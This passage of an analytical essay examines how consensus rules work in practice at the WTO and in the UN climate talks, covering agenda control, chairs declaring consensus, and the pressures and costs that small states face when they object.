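This hypocrisy can also help weak states. *Dilemmas of Global Governance*, a paper on hypocrisy in international organisations, treats it as an inevitable result of contradictory pressures and finds both good and bad consequences. At the WTO, rich governments had affirmed for decades that every member could object, so when African ministers objected at Cancún, nobody could deny that the rule allowed it. If the United States and the EC had openly weighted the votes in 1994, the ministers would have had no rule to invoke.

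### Did poor countries lose?

Steinberg's claim that the results were lopsided is easier to support than his suggestion that some members may have ended up worse off. The patent rules are an obvious source of losses. Beder estimates that companies based in rich countries held about 96% of patents, so stronger protection mostly meant higher payments from poor countries to rich ones. India had built a competitive drug industry under a looser patent law, and hundreds of thousands of Indian farmers protested against patents on seeds.

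Lamp points out that the new agriculture agreement let countries that had subsidised in the past, most of them rich, keep some export subsidies and other trade-distorting support. It barred the others from export subsidies and limited their other trade-distorting support to a small amount. The ministers at Marrakesh adopted a decision acknowledging that farm reform might harm the poorest countries and those that import most of their food.

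Implementing the agreements was also expensive. In a 1999 paper that Steinberg cites, the World Bank economists Michael Finger and Philip Schuler estimated the cost of three of the agreements at roughly $150 million per country. This was more than a year's development budget for many of the poorest members.

Developing countries did make real gains, however. They won an end to the quotas on their textile exports, although rich countries took ten years to remove them, and a better system for settling disputes. Under GATT, a country that lost a case could block the ruling. The United States had responded by using a domestic law, Section 301, to punish countries whose practices it judged unfair, without waiting for an international decision.

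The WTO's near-automatic rulings gave its members a lawful alternative, which they used often. According to figures Steinberg collected in 2009, governments filed 269 complaints in the WTO's first eight years, or about 34 a year, compared with 535 in 46 years of GATT, or about 12 a year. Of the 152 completed cases that began before 2001, 89% ended with a finding of at least one violation. Brazil and India brought cases against both the United States and the EC, though many poorer members complained that they could not afford to litigate.

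Whether a country lost therefore depends partly on what the package is compared with. Some countries, especially poor food importers and those that had relied on weak patents, may well have been worse off for years than they would have been under the old GATT with its best-tariff guarantee intact. The package looks better if the alternative was a world in which the United States increasingly judged its own trade disputes. The power play does not show whether countries lost. Washington evidently made threats because it expected refusals, but a government may refuse a deal that would benefit it in the hope of a better one.

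### What would count against the thesis

Hurd (2013) raised a more basic difficulty in *IL/IR Book Discussion*, commenting on a later chapter in which Steinberg defended realism as an approach to international law. He found the chapter's realism "so encompassing that there is little to disagree with". Hardly anyone denies that powerful states influence the law.

The same worry applies to Steinberg's two kinds of bargaining. If every small state's victory is classed as law-based and every defeat as power-based, no result can count against the theory. A fair test has to classify the bargaining before the result is known, for example by asking whether the states with the largest markets agree and have a workable way to exit. Where both conditions hold, Steinberg should expect a round to close on those states' terms. It would count against his theory if the round didn't, or if small states regularly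 won binding commitments that the United States and the European Union jointly opposed.

*A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff* starts from Steinberg's account of consensus and suggests another way to test the rule's effect. It uses a standard statistical model of trade between pairs of countries to estimate the "depth" of GATT and the WTO, roughly how much they increase trade, and examines whether depth falls as membership grows. If small members' objections have no effect, admitting more of them should change depth very little. A fall in depth would suggest that their objections do constrain other members, though new members might also be harder to satisfy for reasons unrelated to the veto.

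Some scholars doubt that bargaining over rounds is the right thing to study. Lang and Scott (2009), in *The hidden world of WTO governance*, studied two WTO committees and argued that they do important work outsiders rarely see. If officials solve problems there by exchanging information, a theory based on threats and market size leaves out much of what the organisation does. Steinberg (2009), in *The Hidden World of WTO Governance*, replied that the officials represent governments, which direct them, and that there is power politics in and around the committees too. He may be right, but unless he can say what a committee free of power politics would look like, his reply is open to Hurd's objection.

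Defenders of consensus can accept that vetoes are unequal in practice. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* acknowledges that members differ in their ability to maintain a veto, but still credits consensus with many advantages. That position is compatible with most of Steinberg's evidence. The two sides disagree mainly about how often a weaker veto is enough to protect the member holding it.

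### Brazil, India and China

The Doha Round should have been a good test of this argument, since the United States and the EC wanted an ambitious agreement. They didn't get one. By 2009 Steinberg himself was writing that developing countries had become "effective veto-players". He described a system that had moved from American dominance to joint American and European dominance, and then to three poles, with developing countries as the third. In Geneva, "the Quad" had for decades meant the United States, the EC, Japan and Canada, but by then Brazil and India had replaced Japan and Canada.

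He attributed the change to the way developing countries had learned to negotiate, which gives tactics more weight than a strict neorealist would. In the Uruguay Round, they often took a common position on a single issue, and a rich country could break the coalition by offering one member a better deal. In the Doha Round, they bundled several issues, so that each member had something to lose by deserting. He did not attribute the change to economic growth. In a footnote, he rejected the idea that market power had already shifted to developing countries, since the Chinese and Indian markets were still comparatively small.

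His other explanation is that the EC and the United States unintentionally gave up their best threat, which was to exit. In the 1990s and 2000s they signed many trade agreements outside the WTO, partly to put pressure on the countries they left out. By 2009 the EC had such agreements with about 40 countries and the United States with 15. According to Steinberg, each agreement contained its own promise of best tariffs. A partner could therefore refuse a new WTO package and keep its access to the American or European market, so neither power could repeat the manoeuvre of the 1990s.

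These trade agreements protected only the partners, however. In 2009 Brazil, India and China had no such agreement with Washington or Brussels. They were protected because their own markets were becoming too valuable to abandon, and here Steinberg's forecasts proved too cautious. He assumed that China's growth would fall to zero in 2010 and that its economy would shrink by 5% in 2015, but it grew by about 10% and 7% in those years. A poor country with neither a large market nor a trade agreement remained about as exposed as in 1994.

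The large powers used exit to bring everyone into the WTO, but the organisation's own rules also made this harder to repeat. Lamp (2021), in *The Club Approach to Multilateral Trade Lawmaking*, describes how the major trading powers used to make rules among themselves before bringing in the rest. He regards the founding of the WTO as a success for this approach, and also as the reason it has become so difficult since, because new rules now need the support or at least the acquiescence of every member.

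Joint American and European dominance therefore describes GATT and the creation of the WTO much better than anything since. Steinberg's more general argument has held up better. He argues that a government that can leave others worse off for refusing can get their consent to terms they would otherwise reject. But this power is of little use to a government that cannot offer a credible alternative to the WTO, and by 2009 even the United States was losing arguments there. It had proposed letting the two sides in a dispute delete passages they disliked from the Appellate Body's draft rulings, and developing countries blocked this. The United States later used its own right to object, blocking appointments to the Appellate Body until it had no judges left.

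## Who writes the text and who declares consensus

Threats to leave an organisation, like the one that helped close the Uruguay Round, are rare. A large state may not need to make one if it has agenda control, the power to decide which proposals members consider and how they are worded. A government can object to a text only after someone has written it, and in some organisations the chair decides whether the objection counts.

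### How a WTO text is made

Peres (2024), in *Transience of (In)Formality*, describes WTO negotiations as concentric circles. At the centre, a few delegations talk over lunch or coffee, or meet in the Green Room. In the next circle, the chair of a negotiating body holds restricted meetings with technical experts and a handful of members, usually outside the WTO building. The third circle consists of informal meetings for the whole membership, which mainly keep people informed, and the outermost is the formal meeting, held for the record. Deals usually move outwards, so most members first see a text after a smaller group has bargained over it.

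Any WTO member can submit a proposal, and poor countries submitted over half of those made before the 1999 conference in Seattle, according to Narlikar (2001), in *WTO Decision-Making and Developing Countries*. But a chair usually combines the proposals into one document, with help from the WTO's secretariat.

Madeley (2003), in *Decision Making Processes at the WTO*, describes one such document. On 24 August 2003, two and a half weeks before ministers met in Cancún, the chair of the General Council, Carlos Pérez del Castillo, issued a draft declaration "on his own responsibility", meaning that members had not agreed to it. Over the next three days, several developing countries asked him to revise the draft, to annex their own positions as alternatives, or at least to add a covering letter describing the disagreements. He declined to change the draft and sent it to Cancún.

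When a draft offers no alternatives, a government that dislikes it has to ask for a change, and the others can ask for something in return, whereas merging two rival versions of a paragraph requires both sides to give something up. Madeley complains that members at Cancún ended up negotiating with the chairs instead of with one another.

In the last step, all delegations meet, often late at night and close to a deadline, to consider a text that the main players regard as nearly finished. A small delegation can still object, but by then it would be objecting to the whole package.

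### Who gets into the room

In Narlikar's account, the director-general convened the Green Room and usually invited the Quad, along with members that had a strong interest in the subject or a long record of activity. India, Brazil and Jamaica were regulars among developing countries, and Bangladesh came as coordinator of the least developed ones. When the WTO had 142 members, about 20 delegates attended on average, and sometimes as many as 40. The secretariat often kept the guest list confidential to avoid too many requests to attend. Those left out depended on what the invited developing countries chose to tell them.

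At Seattle, African ministers were so angry at being excluded that they announced they would not join a consensus on any declaration. The conference ended without launching a trade round, and Madeley counts the exclusion among the main reasons.

The small meetings then improved in some ways. Organisers began telling all members when a meeting would be held and who would attend, and a member with a strong interest could ask to join. Organisers insisted that the meetings could build consensus but not take decisions, and they circulated minutes of at least some of them. They also started calling them "small group meetings", which Narlikar found almost amusing.

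The changes helped delegations that already knew what they wanted. Narlikar put the average mission at 7.4 people for a developed country and 3.5 for a developing one, with about 1,200 WTO events a year to cover, and 24 countries had no permanent presence in Geneva. A mission of three or four people may not learn that a technical issue affects its country until others have settled it. Informal meetings were called at short notice and held mostly in English, with little translation for French-speaking Africans. Minutes recorded conclusions but not the trade-offs behind them, so a delegate who had missed the bargaining could not easily tell which sentence the deal depended on.

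Delegations that objected at the final stage were told it was too late. The WTO's definition of consensus sets no such deadline, but a delegate who has just read the text for the first time would struggle to argue the point. In February 2002, developing countries proposed written procedures for preparing and running ministerial conferences. The EU and other rich members used their right under the consensus rule to block a decision.

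### What the right to propose is worth

Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal published a model in 1978 that helps quantify agenda control. It was designed for officials who offer voters a take-it-or-leave-it budget, but it fits a chair's draft fairly well.

Suppose the possible agreements lie along a line, and each state wants the outcome as close as possible to its ideal point. The default outcome is 0, a small state's ideal is 3, and a great power's is 10. Both states have a veto.

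If the great power proposes, it has to find something the small state will accept. The default is 3 away from the small state's ideal, so the small state will accept anything up to 3 away on either side, from 0 to 6. The great power proposes 6, which leaves the small state exactly as far from its ideal as it would be with no agreement.

If the small state proposes, it asks for 3. The great power accepts because 3 is 7 away from its ideal, while the default is 10 away.

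If the great power moves the default to −4 before it proposes, much as the United States and the EC did when they planned to leave GATT, refusing would leave the small state 7 away from its ideal of 3. The small state will therefore accept anything up to 3 + 7 = 10, so the great power proposes 10 and gets everything it wants.

| Who proposes | Default | Result | Small state's distance from its ideal | Great power's distance from its ideal |
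|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | 0 | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Small state | 0 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Great power | −4 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Small state | −4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Defenders of consensus are right that the veto matters here. If the great power could impose its will, the result would be 10. With the default at 0, the veto holds it to 6, four points closer to what the small state wants. The veto also ensures that nobody ends up worse off than under the default. But the great power can still take the whole gain from the agreement. The result moves from 3 to 6 when the great power writes the text instead of the small state, although the vetoes are the same.

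The model also poses a problem for Steinberg, who expects bargaining based on equal procedural rights to share the gains roughly evenly. The great power gets 6 without threatening anybody or using the size of its market. An equal right to object does not produce a roughly even split unless states also have something like an equal chance to propose.

The third row fits Steinberg's account of the Uruguay Round better. In the fourth row, the small state still writes the text, and worsening the default gains the great power nothing, because the small state asks for 3 and the great power has even more reason to accept. A threat to leave works in this model only for a state that can also shape the proposal.

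All this depends on strong assumptions. The model assumes that the proposer makes a single offer that nobody can amend. A plenary at three in the morning comes close to that, but two weeks of open drafting does not, and a small state that can make counter-offers should end up between 3 and 6. The model also assumes that a state that refuses loses nothing except the agreement. Finally, the small state has to believe that the default has moved, even though a default of −4 would leave the great power 14 away from its ideal instead of 10.

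The line represents only one issue, so the two states cannot trade a concession on fish for one on patents. Low notes that if winners could compensate losers without friction, requiring everyone's agreement would not stop a change that made members better off in total. Between 3 and 10, however, there is no total gain to share, because each step towards one state's ideal is a step away from the other's.

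The most important assumption is probably that the great power knows exactly what the small state wants. Suppose it thinks the small state's ideal is equally likely to be 2 or 3. A state with an ideal of 2 would reject anything above 4. Proposing 6 would succeed half the time, for an average gain of 3 over the default, while proposing 4 would always succeed and gain 4. So the great power should propose 4, and a small state whose ideal is really 3 finishes only 1 away from it. Small states therefore have a good reason to sound more reluctant than they are, which gives large states a good reason to find out, over lunch for example, what small states would really accept.

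### Who decides that nobody has objected

At the WTO, a chair has little legal room to declare a consensus once a delegate has formally objected. In practice, objections from major trading powers have counted for more than others. Narlikar quotes a description of the GATT tradition in which one obstinate party could not block progress unless it was a major trading power. Madeley saw the same double standard in 2003. When the big developed countries agreed, people spoke of an emerging consensus and asked the rest to join it, but there was no consensus if one or two of those countries disagreed with most members.

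Chairs of the UN climate talks have much more freedom, because governments never agreed on what consensus means there. The talks are held under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a 1992 treaty that nearly every country has joined. Depledge (2024), in *The challenge of consensus decision-making in UN climate negotiations*, explains that governments were supposed to adopt rules of procedure at their first conference, in 1995. The draft rules allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil exporters opposed this, advised by lobbyists who openly passed notes to their delegates in the hall. Donor countries, including the United States, also wanted decisions about money to require consensus. Governments have applied the draft rules, except the one on voting, ever since.

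By custom, the president of the conference says "I hear no objections, it is so decided" and bangs the gavel. A president who does this over an objection is hard to stop, because the draft rules require a simple majority to overturn a chair's ruling on a point of order, and a lone objector is unlikely to have one.

Chairs also have gentler methods. In Apolitical's *What characterises a good President and a good Presidency?*, Yvo de Boer, former head of the climate secretariat, recalls a Japanese negotiator who kept rejecting proposals. Her instructions were to follow the consensus, but she sat next to the chair and spoke first, before any consensus had formed. The organisers reversed the speaking order, and the objections stopped.

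### Copenhagen, 2009

The Copenhagen climate conference was meant to produce a global deal to follow the first targets under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that committed industrialised countries to limit their emissions. On the last day, about 30 leaders worked on a text, and the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the final version among themselves. President Obama announced the Copenhagen Accord to the press before most delegations had seen it.

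The closing session opened at three in the morning, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–19 December 2009* (2009). Danish Prime Minister Lars Løkke Rasmussen, who was presiding, gave delegations an hour to read the text and decide. Tuvalu said that announcing a deal before bringing it to the meeting was disrespectful to the UN system. Bolivia took offence at having 60 minutes to decide on the lives of millions. Venezuela, Cuba, Nicaragua and Sudan also attacked the accord or its drafting. Most other groups supported it, including the EU, the African Union and the least developed countries.

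Britain suggested adopting the accord and recording who had objected. It said Slovenia had pointed to a UN precedent for this. Rasmussen replied that consensus did not allow it. After more than two hours of informal talks on the floor, the conference agreed to "take note" of the accord, which left it without the status of a decision.

A few mostly small states blocked a text that every major power supported, which should not have happened if consensus were only a disguise for great-power dominance. But the objectors gained less than this suggests. Within a year, over 140 countries had declared their support for the accord, and more than 80 had submitted targets or planned actions. Governments formally adopted its main elements at the next conference.

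### Cancún, 2010

That conference met in Cancún, where WTO ministers had failed to reach agreement seven years earlier. On the opening day, Papua New Guinea asked to allow a vote "when all else fails". Bolivia replied that the problem at Copenhagen had been disregard for the multilateral process, not the consensus rule, and that governments had to preserve the rule. India and Saudi Arabia also wanted to keep it.

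Twelve days later, Bolivia was the only one of 194 parties to oppose the final package. Its delegation argued that the text put off new Kyoto targets indefinitely and could lead to a system of voluntary pledges. It also pointed out that one decision referred to a document that did not exist yet. Third World Network reported that the Bolivian ambassador, Pablo Solón, said consensus required the absence of any explicit objection, which is practically the WTO's definition.

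The conference president, Mexico's foreign minister Patricia Espinosa, adopted the package anyway and had Bolivia's position entered in the record. "Consensus does not mean that one country has the right of veto," she said, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 November* (2010). The American delegate supported her and said that the climate talks had never adopted their rules and had worked by something closer to general agreement, and delegates stood and cheered.

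Espinosa did almost exactly what Britain had proposed to Rasmussen. Neither the rules nor the distribution of power had changed in the meantime. Monheim (2015), in *The management of multilateral negotiations*, drew on 55 interviews with negotiators, officials and observers and concluded that the main difference was how the hosts ran the talks. Everyone he interviewed said that the Danish process had not been transparent, whereas 76% called the Mexican process transparent and 87% called it inclusive. Espinosa repeated throughout the fortnight that there was "no Mexican text", and when she released a compromise on the last day, she got a standing ovation. Rasmussen had taken over as president only for the final days, and had told the hall that he did not know "your rules".

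Those interviews call for some caution because people who have been through a failure and then a success tend to remember the second host more kindly. Monheim also acknowledges that negotiators had already done much of the drafting for Cancún at Copenhagen, and that after Copenhagen governments feared another collapse might end the UN talks. Third World Network describes an "all or nothing" mood in which many developing countries accepted texts they had doubts about.

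The number of objectors probably mattered more directly. Bolivia objected alone in 2010, whereas three Latin American allies, Sudan and Tuvalu had joined it in 2009. The Mexicans had deliberately courted the Latin American governments that felt slighted in Copenhagen, so their management of the talks seems to have worked largely by isolating Bolivia. Even then, Monheim calls the overruling of Bolivia a "borderline decision". Espinosa would have found it much harder to declare consensus if two or three other governments had also objected.

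### Overruling a large state

Solón warned the hall that "it may be Bolivia tonight, but it could be any country tomorrow", as quoted in Ecolomics International's *Cancun 2010 Analyses*. Two years later, the conference president overrode an objection from Russia.

The 2012 climate conference in Doha had to extend the Kyoto Protocol. Russia had a large stock of unused emission allowances from the first round of targets, and the draft limited how many a country could carry forward. Third World Network reported that people in the hall were whispering about Russia's unhappiness with this limit before the final session began. The conference's Qatari president, Abdullah bin Hamad al-Attiyah, then gavelled the main decisions through in two minutes and overruled Russia's procedural objection, according to Wuppertal Institute's *Doha*. Russia could only protest after the decisions had passed. Depledge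 writes that al-Attiyah had ignored an unmistakable Russian request to speak, which Belarus and Ukraine supported.

So a chair has overruled a large state with a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. But Russia's cooperation mattered less than its size suggests. Russia had already opposed a second round of Kyoto targets and took on none, so the other parties could proceed without it.

Russia also retaliated in June 2013, when it, Belarus and Ukraine held up one strand of the talks in Bonn for a whole two-week session by demanding clearer rules on decision-making. "Our process is very sick," said a Russian delegate quoted in The Moscow Times (2013). The subject went onto the agenda of the next conference and has since become a formality. Bolivia could in principle have tried the same thing, since a state doesn't need great power to block an agenda, but a government that expects to need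 the others' goodwill might hesitate.

Depledge's history records no case in which a chair overruled the United States or China. The president of the Paris conference in 2015 declared the Paris Agreement adopted without acknowledging Nicaragua's request to speak. In 2018 the United States, Russia and Saudi Arabia blocked a text that would "welcome" a scientific report on 1.5°C of warming. In 2021 objections from China, India and South Africa changed the "phaseout" of coal to a "phase down" at the last minute. These cases are few, and they differ in the number of objectors as well as the objectors' size. They suggest that a chair will overrule a government that is nearly alone in objecting and whose participation the agreement does not need. Small states fit that description more often than large ones, but Russia also fit it when it was overruled in 2012.

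### The case for small rooms

Defenders of the Green Room can fairly argue that 166 members cannot easily draft a text together. If each spoke for five minutes on a draft, a single round of comments would take almost 14 hours. The closing session of the Copenhagen climate talks lasted nearly 13 hours, and Saudi Arabia's delegate called it the worst he had ever attended. Including everyone's proposals in the text is also impractical. The climate negotiators' draft had reached nearly 200 pages by June 2009.

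Small groups are therefore unavoidable, but governments can still choose who joins them, who drafts the text and how early everyone else sees the result. Mexico also used small groups in 2010, including some that delegates called green rooms. But other delegations could walk in, pairs of ministers from a rich and a poor country led the talks on the hardest issues, and everyone could follow progress in regular open sessions.

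The WTO could also fix the membership of the small group. After Seattle, Mexico proposed replacing the Green Room with a "Glass Room" of 34 members, made up of the 15 largest traders and 19 others chosen by region. Narlikar opposed any such board because it would make the existing hierarchy permanent, whereas a country left out of an informal meeting might at least get into the next one. She preferred to keep consensus but require those present to endorse a decision actively. That would help a delegate who is present but afraid to object, though it would do less for one who learns what a text means only after the others have settled it.

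The other defence is that coalitions speak for states left out of the drafting. Sometimes they do, but at Copenhagen some members disagreed with those speaking for them. Grenada's prime minister helped draft the accord on behalf of the small island states, and Grenada stood by the result, but Tuvalu, a member of the same alliance, rejected it. The African Union supported the accord, while Sudan, one of its members, denounced it.

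The line model suggests why. Suppose a coalition contains states with ideals of 3 and 5, and sends the second into the room. With a default of 0, that state will accept anything up to 10, while its partner will accept nothing above 6. If the great power gets the negotiator to agree to 10, the partner must either accept it or object alone in the final meeting, against its own group. If the more reluctant state had been in the room, the great power could have obtained no more than 6, and the state with an ideal of 5 would have been better off too. A coalition can avoid the problem by having its negotiators leave the room to consult before they agree to anything, as the African and ACP ministers did at Cancún in 2003.

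## What it costs a small state to object

By the time a text reaches the final meeting, a government that dislikes it may have nothing left but its right to object. For that right to work as a veto, the government needs a delegate in the room who understands what the text would do to the country, and it must be able to withstand whatever other governments do in response. Those governments must also respect the objection rather than bring the same proposal back a month later.

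Kwa (2003), in *Power Politics in the WTO*, quotes B. L. Das, a former Indian ambassador to GATT, on how negotiators from developing countries tend to give way. They oppose a proposal firmly, sometimes almost to the end, then drop the objection and remain "sullenly silent". At that moment, the consequences of blocking the decision seem worse to them than the obligations they will have to carry later.

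### In the room, with the text

Almost all WTO members have a mission within a few minutes' drive of its headquarters in Geneva, according to *A Place Created for Trade Negotiations*, from WITA, a trade association in Washington. The WTO runs a week of briefings for members and observers without one. Ten countries sent close to 20 people in June 2024, according to the WTO's *Geneva Week invites participants to delve into recent developments in international trade* (2024), though other countries without missions may have sent nobody.

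The total diplomatic staff of missions in Geneva also grew more than fivefold between 1982 and 2012, according to the WTO, and many more negotiators now come from developing countries.

Missions still vary widely in size. *Making Offers They Can't Refuse*, a philosophical paper on power at the WTO, cites a 2014 book by the trade scholar Rorden Wilkinson, according to which China and Japan each had more than 20 people working on WTO business, most members had fewer than five, and Armenia, Guinea-Bissau and Namibia each had one. Russia, which joined in 2012, decided to send 32, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Send 32-Member Permanent Mission to WTO*. Kwa counted 40 to 50 WTO meetings in an ordinary week, so a lone official who attended two a day would miss at least 30.

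Delegates who attend a meeting may still not understand what is being discussed. Van der Ven and Luke, summarising research on Africa's part in the WTO, report that African missions are typically understaffed and also cover other international organisations. Some of the ambassadors interviewed for that research said that addressing a shortage of people who can draft legal text was a priority. The WTO and donor governments do offer training, and three programmes brought together 35 officials from poorer members and observers in 2025, according to the WTO (2025).

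Training is of limited use when time is short. At the Doha conference in 2001, members received a final declaration with new wording on the environment on the morning of 14 November and adopted it that afternoon. One delegate told Kwa about asking the minister how the mission could possibly cover the roughly 16 areas that the text would open to negotiation. The minister agreed to the text anyway.

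### Pressure at Doha

Most of what outsiders know about penalties for objecting at Doha comes from Kwa, who worked for Focus on the Global South, a Bangkok organisation strongly critical of the WTO. Kwa conducted almost 30 interviews after the conference, mainly with delegates from developing countries. Most interviewees would speak only anonymously because they feared for their jobs or expected pressure on their governments. Readers therefore cannot check a statement from "an African delegate" with the government concerned, or tell how many countries the stories cover.

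The delegates' most consistent complaint was that American and European officials bypassed them by telephoning presidents and ministers, who then told their delegations to soften their positions or not to stand in the way. The evidence for this goes beyond the interviews. The *Hindustan Times* published a transcript of a call that the British prime minister, Tony Blair, made to India's prime minister, Atal Behari Vajpayee, around midnight on 13 November. Blair said he believed that 142 of 143 countries had signed up. Vajpayee replied that this was not so and that there was a lot of opposition, and Blair conceded that he must have been misinformed. Blair made no threat in the published exchange, but a government that believes it is the last one holding out has a strong reason to give in, even if it is mistaken.

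The evidence of threats to trade and aid is more mixed. An African delegate, asked why his country had not blocked the outcome, said the EU would have removed its preferences on beef and sugar. Another delegate said 35% of their country's exports went to the United States, "so we just have to keep our mouths shut". Neither described an explicit threat. An African negotiator said aid made up 40 or 50% of some countries' budgets, so a finance minister would take a threat to it seriously even if a trade official did not.

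Kwa also quotes two documents. One is a letter, sent three days before the conference, in which Zoellick, the US trade representative, told an ambassador that Washington was "discouraged" by how consistently and vocally the ambassador's country had opposed American positions. The other is an ambassador's leaked account of a meeting where American officials said that help in other areas would depend on support in Geneva. Kwa names neither country, and the second document gives only one side's version, but together they make it hard to dismiss the interviews as complaints from the losing side.

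The claims about ambassadors also vary in quality. The trade journal *Inside US Trade* reported that Zoellick complained publicly in January 2002 that Pakistan's ambassador ignored his own government. A Central American ambassador lost his job after Doha, but Kwa cites no document connecting the two events. Egypt's government promoted its ambassador to junior minister, so she did not return to Geneva. The claim that it really removed her for her views rests only on "the talk in Geneva".

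Officials answered some of this, mostly in general terms. Mike Moore, then the WTO's director-general, said in a speech a few months later that "No country is forced to sign our agreements." That is true, but it doesn't address what a country would have lost by not signing. Stuart Harbinson, the Hong Kong ambassador who wrote the draft, told Kwa that a chair has to put out something "that the majority would at least tolerate". He thought the attacks of 11 September had made some ministers more willing to compromise, but called this "just a bit of a feeling". A delegate from an EU country said that developing countries were outside the final meetings because they hadn't spoken up earlier. None of them addressed the particular calls and letters.

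The last session gives the best evidence of whether others respect a small state's objection. Barbados, Cuba, India, Jamaica and Zimbabwe all asked to change the passages on the Singapore issues. Zimbabwe's ambassador, Boniface Chidyausiku, who spoke on the record, recalled that the meeting adjourned while Moore negotiated with India but not the other four. India got a statement from the Qatari chairman that any member could later stop negotiations on these issues until it was ready to join an explicit consensus. The secretariat then told the other four that it was too late for amendments.

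Other members responded very differently when the United States stood alone the following year. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* recounts that the United States held up a decision on poor countries' access to medicines from its deadline in December 2002 until August 2003. Some governments described the matter as life or death for thousands of Africans, but nobody asked for a vote, and the other members kept negotiating.

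### The price of an objection

Suppose a proposal would cost a small state $40 million a year. If the state objects, the proposal fails, but there is a 50% chance that an angry trading partner withdraws preferences worth $100 million a year. The expected penalty is

0.5 × 100 = 50 million dollars.

The small state's expected penalty for objecting is more than the 40 million it would save, so it stays silent. A large state would save the same 40 million but has only 10 million at risk. Its expected penalty is 5 million, so it objects.

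Suppose a large state and a small state have the same formal veto and dislike a proposal equally, but only the large state objects. Anyone reading the minutes would conclude that only the large state had a problem with the text. This is one way the "invisible weighting" that Steinberg describes can work.

The small state would object if it put the chance of retaliation below 40%. A powerful state therefore needs to punish objectors only often enough to keep other states' estimates above 40%. It also benefits from being vague, because an explicit threat can embarrass the government that makes it, whereas a letter expressing disappointment leaves the recipient to estimate how likely retaliation is.

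The example overstates the veto's power by assuming that one objection kills the proposal. *Making Offers They Can't Refuse* points out that a text can survive a blocked consensus. If nearly everyone supports it, it will probably be the starting point for the next meeting, and the objector will have to object again. Suppose each objection carries only a 10% risk of losing the preferences. One objection then has an expected cost of 10 million and is well worth making. But five objections carry a 41% chance of losing them at some point (1 − 0.9⁵), for an expected cost of 41 million, so a state that foresaw five rounds would not object at all.

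### Waiting for someone else to object

A single objection blocks a decision for everyone, so each state that opposes the decision would rather another state objected. Zimbabwe and Jamaica benefited from the statement India obtained at Doha, and African ministers could invoke its promise of explicit consensus at Cancún two years later.

Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. Suppose several states would each lose 40 million from a proposal, and any state that objects faces an expected penalty of 20 million. A state that is the only opponent will object. If there are two opponents and neither knows what the other will do, each may stay silent in the hope that the other objects. In the equilibrium where objecting and staying silent carry the same expected loss, each stays silent half the time, and the proposal passes unopposed 25% of the time. An objection becomes less likely as the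 number of opponents grows. With ten, each stays silent about 93% of the time, and nobody objects in 46% of cases.

Real delegates can talk to one another beforehand, which ought to make objecting easier, but they also watch one another in the room. An African delegate told Kwa that India had raised its flag first in the closing session at Doha, but the chair first called on six or seven supporters of the text, whose speeches drew applause. Several countries dropped or softened their planned objections. The delegate thought India looked alone although many in the room sympathised with it.

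A coalition can spread the cost. Suppose ten states are each in the position of the first small state, with a 50% chance of losing 100 million if they object alone. If they object together and the powerful state is willing to punish only one of them, picked at random, each has a 5% chance of losing its preferences. The expected penalty falls to 5 million, which each state will accept to save 40 million. This works only if punishing ten states is harder than punishing one, as it usually is, because withdrawing preferences from dozens of countries would disrupt the punisher's own importers and make the motive obvious. Joining would not help a state if the punisher were prepared to penalize every member.

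Consensus also helps a coalition because the proposer has to silence every member. If pressure has a 90% chance of silencing each of ten states, and the outcomes are independent, it silences all ten only about 35% of the time. But the outcomes aren't independent, because as some members drop out, those left become more exposed. One delegate said that many delegations objected on a Friday in January 2002 to Moore chairing the new trade talks, but that by Monday only four still did, most of the others having received instructions from home.

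At Doha, the organisers weakened this protection by letting a few ministers into the final Green Room to represent whole groups and turning other delegates away. Kwa writes that the groups' members had not been consulted or given up their right to negotiate for themselves, although Tanzania's minister told them afterwards that they had given the representatives a mandate. Nigeria represented the African Group, Kenya the ACP states and Tanzania the least developed countries, so pressure that the coalitions were supposed to spread fell on three governments. Nigeria had denounced the draft in writing on 29 October, but was silent on the last night. At Cancún, by contrast, the spokesmen consulted their members before answering. Madeley describes the developing countries there as more united and confident than before.

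### Can a state with a veto be dominated?

*Making Offers They Can't Refuse* argues that powerful states can dominate weaker ones even under consensus rules. The paper draws on political philosophy associated with Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett, in which one party dominates another when it holds arbitrary power over it. Domination in this sense has three parts. The stronger party can reliably change what the weaker one does, but not the reverse. The weaker party depends on the relationship, meaning that leaving would do it too much harm. And the weaker party has little or no control over how the stronger one uses its power.

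On this view, domination doesn't require anyone to behave badly. A slave with a kind master is still dominated, and so is one who occasionally wins a day's rest against the master's wishes. Neither Malta's success over the Helsinki Final Act nor a trade deal that favours the rich would therefore prove whether small states are dominated.

Lovett holds that reliable, enforced rules are enough to make power non-arbitrary. The paper rejects this because a carefully enforced legal code for slavery would then count as progress towards freedom. It follows Pettit, who requires that the weaker party have some control. For instance, doctors have great power over sick patients, but patients keep a fair amount of control because doctors need their informed consent.

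The paper argues that a veto gives small states less of this protection than it appears to. One reason is that a small state exposes itself when it objects, and it has to object repeatedly. The other is that the poorest states, unlike rich ones, bargain for things they need, and a government in urgent need may take a bad offer now instead of holding out for a fair one. It also has to worry that rich states will lose interest and make their deals elsewhere. If a country pays a 10% tariff in a large market and its competitor's tariff falls from 10% to zero, its exports suffer even though nobody has raised a barrier against it. Michael Froman, the US trade representative, warned poor countries about this in 2013, two months before a WTO conference in Bali. He said that "Big countries will always have options" and that poor countries would suffer most if negotiations moved out of the WTO.

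One objection from within the same school of philosophy is that trade negotiators mostly make offers, and Pettit denies that the power to make an offer is enough for domination, since someone who can turn it down keeps every option they had before. The paper replies with the case of a millionaire who promises, with no conditions, to pay a dying child's medical bills in two months. The promise isn't legally binding and no one else will help, so the mother will spend those two months trying not to displease him, even if he never thinks of changing his mind. The paper concludes that offers can dominate when the recipient urgently needs what is on offer and the other party controls access to it.

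The example is persuasive, but it adds little to the case against the conduct at Doha. Pettit already accepts that taking away a benefit someone has come to rely on can count as interference, and preferences on beef and sugar are benefits of that kind. The broader claim about offers matters more for aid or market access that a country has never had. But if a rich state can dominate a poor one merely by being its best hope of escaping poverty, as that claim implies, the remedy may lie more in reducing poverty than in changing how the WTO takes decisions.

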